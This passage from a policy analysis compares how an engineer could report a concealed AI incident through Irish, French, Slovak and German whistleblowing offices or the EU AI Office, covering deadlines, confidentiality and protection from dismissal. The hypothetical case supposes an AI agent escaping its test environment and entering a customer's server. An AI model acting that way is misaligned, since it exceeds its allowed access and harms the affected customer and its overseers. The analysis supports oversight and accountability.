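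She would still have 15 days to ask the office to suspend a dismissal while she went to court. The office doesn't need to understand AI to do this, because it has to judge the reason for the dismissal, not how serious the incident was.

### Berlin

Before reporting to Germany's external reporting office, the engineer should check whether the Whistleblower Protection Act's list of covered rules includes the AI Act. If it does not, she could rely on Article 87 of the AI Act, or on data protection or network security rules if the facts support that. The office would give her report to a case officer, who might not examine it properly until the three-month deadline for feedback approached.

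Section 29 of the German Act lets the office demand information from her employer. Case officers seldom use this power, and using it here could be a mistake, because the manager would learn from a federal letter about one log that someone had reported it. They usually remove identifying details and relay questions instead, which would suit her better. With her consent, they could try this with the AI Office, though the uncertainty about forwarding would still apply.

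The office cannot stop a dismissal. She would have to go to a labour court, normally within three weeks of receiving written notice.

### Brussels

If the engineer uses the AI Office's tool, she should know by about day 20 whether the Office considers itself competent, two weeks before her report might reach a second recipient in Ireland.

The AI Office also has the company's answer, which no national office has. Once it knows which incident to look for, it can check whether the answer mentions that incident. It can then demand the log and fine the company, but it could do nothing if the company dismissed the whistleblower.

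| Route | Days to each step | Who reads the file | Who can question the provider about the incident | Who can stop or remedy a dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | Acknowledge 7; forward 14; second recipient 35; feedback about 98, or six months from acknowledgement | Commissioner's staff, then one or more recipients | Commissioner, if he accepts the report | Circuit Court; Workplace Relations Commission |
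| France | Acknowledge about 7; no fixed limit for redirecting; feedback 3 to 6 months | Listed authority, possibly also the Défenseur | Listed authorities, within their own fields | Labour court |
| Slovakia | Acknowledge 7; feedback 3 to 6 months; 15 to request a suspension | Whistleblower office, possibly a prosecutor | Prosecutor, if a crime is suspected | Whistleblower office for 30 days, then a court |
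| Germany | Acknowledge 7; feedback 3 to 6 months | Case officer, then another authority | Reporting office, under Section 29 | Labour court |
| AI Office | Acknowledge about 10; competence about 20; feedback 3 to 6 months | Three designated staff, then investigators | AI Office | Nobody in Brussels; national bodies only |

### Expertise, secrecy and speed

The AI Office's safety staff have a clear advantage in judging whether the incident was serious enough to report. National AI regulators may be able to help, because the AI Act requires states to give them adequate technical resources. But a lawyer in any national office could see that the draft had a paragraph mentioning an incident and that it was deleted from the final answer. Some AI disclosures will therefore need less technical knowledge than their subject suggests.

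The log needs careful handling because it may show how the agent escaped and help someone repeat the attack. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) describes the AI Office's platform as ISO-certified. National offices also have secure channels, but each office that stores the log gives attackers another target. The Protected Disclosures Commissioner reports that a random cyberattack hit some of his office's systems at the end of 2025, with minimal effect on its work.

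Koivula and Koch say that photographing evidence with a personal device, with Wi-Fi turned off, is generally safer than taking screenshots on work equipment. The company is less likely to notice, but the photograph may still contain trade secrets or dangerous technical details. In this case, the log's reference number and date should be enough.

The AI Office could help hide the engineer's identity by requesting all the company's incident logs since the model's release. A complaint from the customer whose server the agent entered might also help. If that customer builds its own products on the model, it can complain to the Commission in its own name, and such complaints can cover incident reporting, according to CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations*. The AI Office could then question the provider without relying on the engineer's report. This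 works only if the customer has discovered the intrusion. If the engineer told the customer herself, whistleblowing law might not protect her.

Reporting directly gets the incident investigated fastest, but it does nothing to help her keep her job. Slovakia can act fastest on a dismissal but has no authority over the company's answer. An office that forwards the report delays the investigation without necessarily protecting her any better.

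### Advice before she chooses

Some services now advise AI workers specifically. AIWI's Third Opinion, described by Koivula and Koch, is for people who are unsure whether they have a reason for concern. An employee anonymously submits a question that contains no confidential information and helps AIWI choose a panel of experts to answer it. Koch founded AIWI, so this description of the service is not independent. The engineer might ask whether a provider should normally report an agent that read files outside its test environment. Because there are few providers of advanced models, even a general question about a recent incident could reveal which company she works for.

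Another organisation, Psst, lets people deposit encrypted information in a digital "safe" and ask for free legal advice. Depositors can choose to hear from Psst only if other people raise similar concerns. This could help the engineer if a colleague shares her concern and also makes a deposit, because two reports are harder to trace to one person. But waiting for a colleague to do so delays the investigation, and a deposit may not count as a report that triggers protection.

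She should therefore speak to a lawyer before sharing company information with any support organisation. In Ireland, what she tells a solicitor, barrister or trade union official while getting legal advice can be a protected disclosure. The Act has no equivalent clause for the support organisations AIWI and Psst. Koivula and Koch point out that the Directive protects individuals who help a whistleblower, but not organisations.

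The best arrangement would combine a lawyer who knows local employment law with an expert who understands AI. AIWI says it can put workers in touch with lawyers who advise them for free, and can supplement that advice with its own AI expertise. General services, such as Transparency International Ireland's legal advice centre or France's Maison des lanceurs d'alerte, could seek the same technical help without hiring their own AI specialist. The AI Office also offers advice, but AIWI describes it as covering the reporting process and whether the channel is appropriate, so it would not cover how the engineer could contest a dismissal in Paris.

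### The AI Office alone

One possible design would send every report about a general-purpose model straight to the AI Office, bypassing national whistleblowing offices. The same people would receive reports from Dublin and Bratislava, so they could notice when a provider's staff in several countries described the same problem. The investigators would get the report directly, and fewer officials would learn the engineer's name.

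National offices receive so few technical reports that they would also have little chance to become good at this work, and training a specialist in each one would be hard to justify.

AIWI quotes two anonymous employees of leading AI companies who wanted a dedicated channel for disclosures, including one who wanted to be certain that using it was authorised. Two quotations are weak evidence of how common that view is. Blueprint for Free Speech's *EU launches world’s first whistleblower mailbox for AI* argues that regulators investigating powerful companies depend on insiders. It cites Lukasz Krupski, a former Tesla employee who won Blueprint's whistleblowing prize in 2023.

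This design works well if nobody identifies the engineer. If her manager does, she has to explain the whole case to a national court or office just as she loses her income. The Office can make a company produce a log but cannot make it reinstate an employee, which fits Pingen's description of the tool as a support for enforcing the AI Act.

### A national office as the only entry point

Under the opposite design, everyone would report to a national office, which would then send AI cases to Brussels. Koivula and Koch expected whistleblowers to get the strongest protection by reporting through national authorities. If the engineer were dismissed, an office that already had her report could respond within days, and its staff would know the local courts and their deadlines. The office could also send the data protection part of her report to the right regulator, whereas the AI Office supervises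 only AI.

A national office that kept the file open, as Germany's does, could also ask whether the AI Office had acted, so the engineer would not have to challenge the Commission alone.

Making this the only route would still be a mistake. Nobody has settled whether national offices may forward these reports, and in Ireland finding a recipient could take five weeks. The EU would also have to withdraw the Directive's protection for people who report directly to EU institutions. The engineer would then depend on the speed and security of the authority in whichever country her employer chose for its European office.

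### A division of the work

Under the third design, the AI Office would investigate while national bodies advised and protected the whistleblower. The engineer would send her report to the AI Office and show a national office only the confirmation of receipt. The national office could help her if she were dismissed, without seeing the log or understanding how the agent escaped.

The main danger of this division is that each office would assume the other was helping her. Belgian whistleblowers, who may have to deal with three bodies, already face this kind of problem. The division could also expose her to leaks from two offices instead of one, although a national office that holds no technical file has less to leak. These risks seem easier to manage than the lack of protection in Brussels or the delays of a compulsory national route.

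The design would need a written agreement between the AI Office and the national offices. At the engineer's request, the AI Office should give her a signed statement of when she reported and on what subject, so that she can prove in court that she reported. It should also warn her and, if she consents, the national office before it asks the company a question that could expose her. It should tell both when it closes the case. These promises would need short deadlines, because a worker in Bratislava has only 15 days to request a suspension.

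Belgium's Federal Ombudsman already has an agreement with the audit regulator on exchanging reports. NEIWA, the authorities' network, could draft a template agreement for AI so that each member would not have to write its own from scratch.

National laws would need changes too. Ireland should list the AI Office of Ireland as a recipient of reports about AI systems, and state that recipients may send reports about model providers to the Commission with the whistleblower's consent. France should add AI to the decree it has promised to revise. Slovakia should say who can grant protected status when the Commission punishes the offence. States that protect only reports in listed fields should add the AI Act to their lists, so that whistleblowers don't have to argue in court that Article 87 protects them.

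Few extra staff might be needed. Each national office would need a contact for AI cases, trained by the AI Office, and a deputy. The AI Office would need someone to answer national offices quickly, without giving them access to its investigation files. A national office could take technical questions to its country's AI regulator, but it should ask for the whistleblower's consent before sharing any detail that might identify her. Lawyers for dismissed workers would probably cost more than any of these posts.

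Even if there were an agreement with Brussels, the engineer's chances of keeping her job would depend on where she worked. Slovakia's office can suspend a dismissal, and the agreement would not give the Irish, French or German offices that power.

Without waiting for any of these reforms, she could divide the work herself by seeing an employment lawyer, reporting through the AI Office's tool and keeping the confirmation. She should see the lawyer early, because the time limits for seeking a suspension in Slovakia, suing in Germany or applying for interim relief in Ireland could all pass before the AI Office gives her any feedback.
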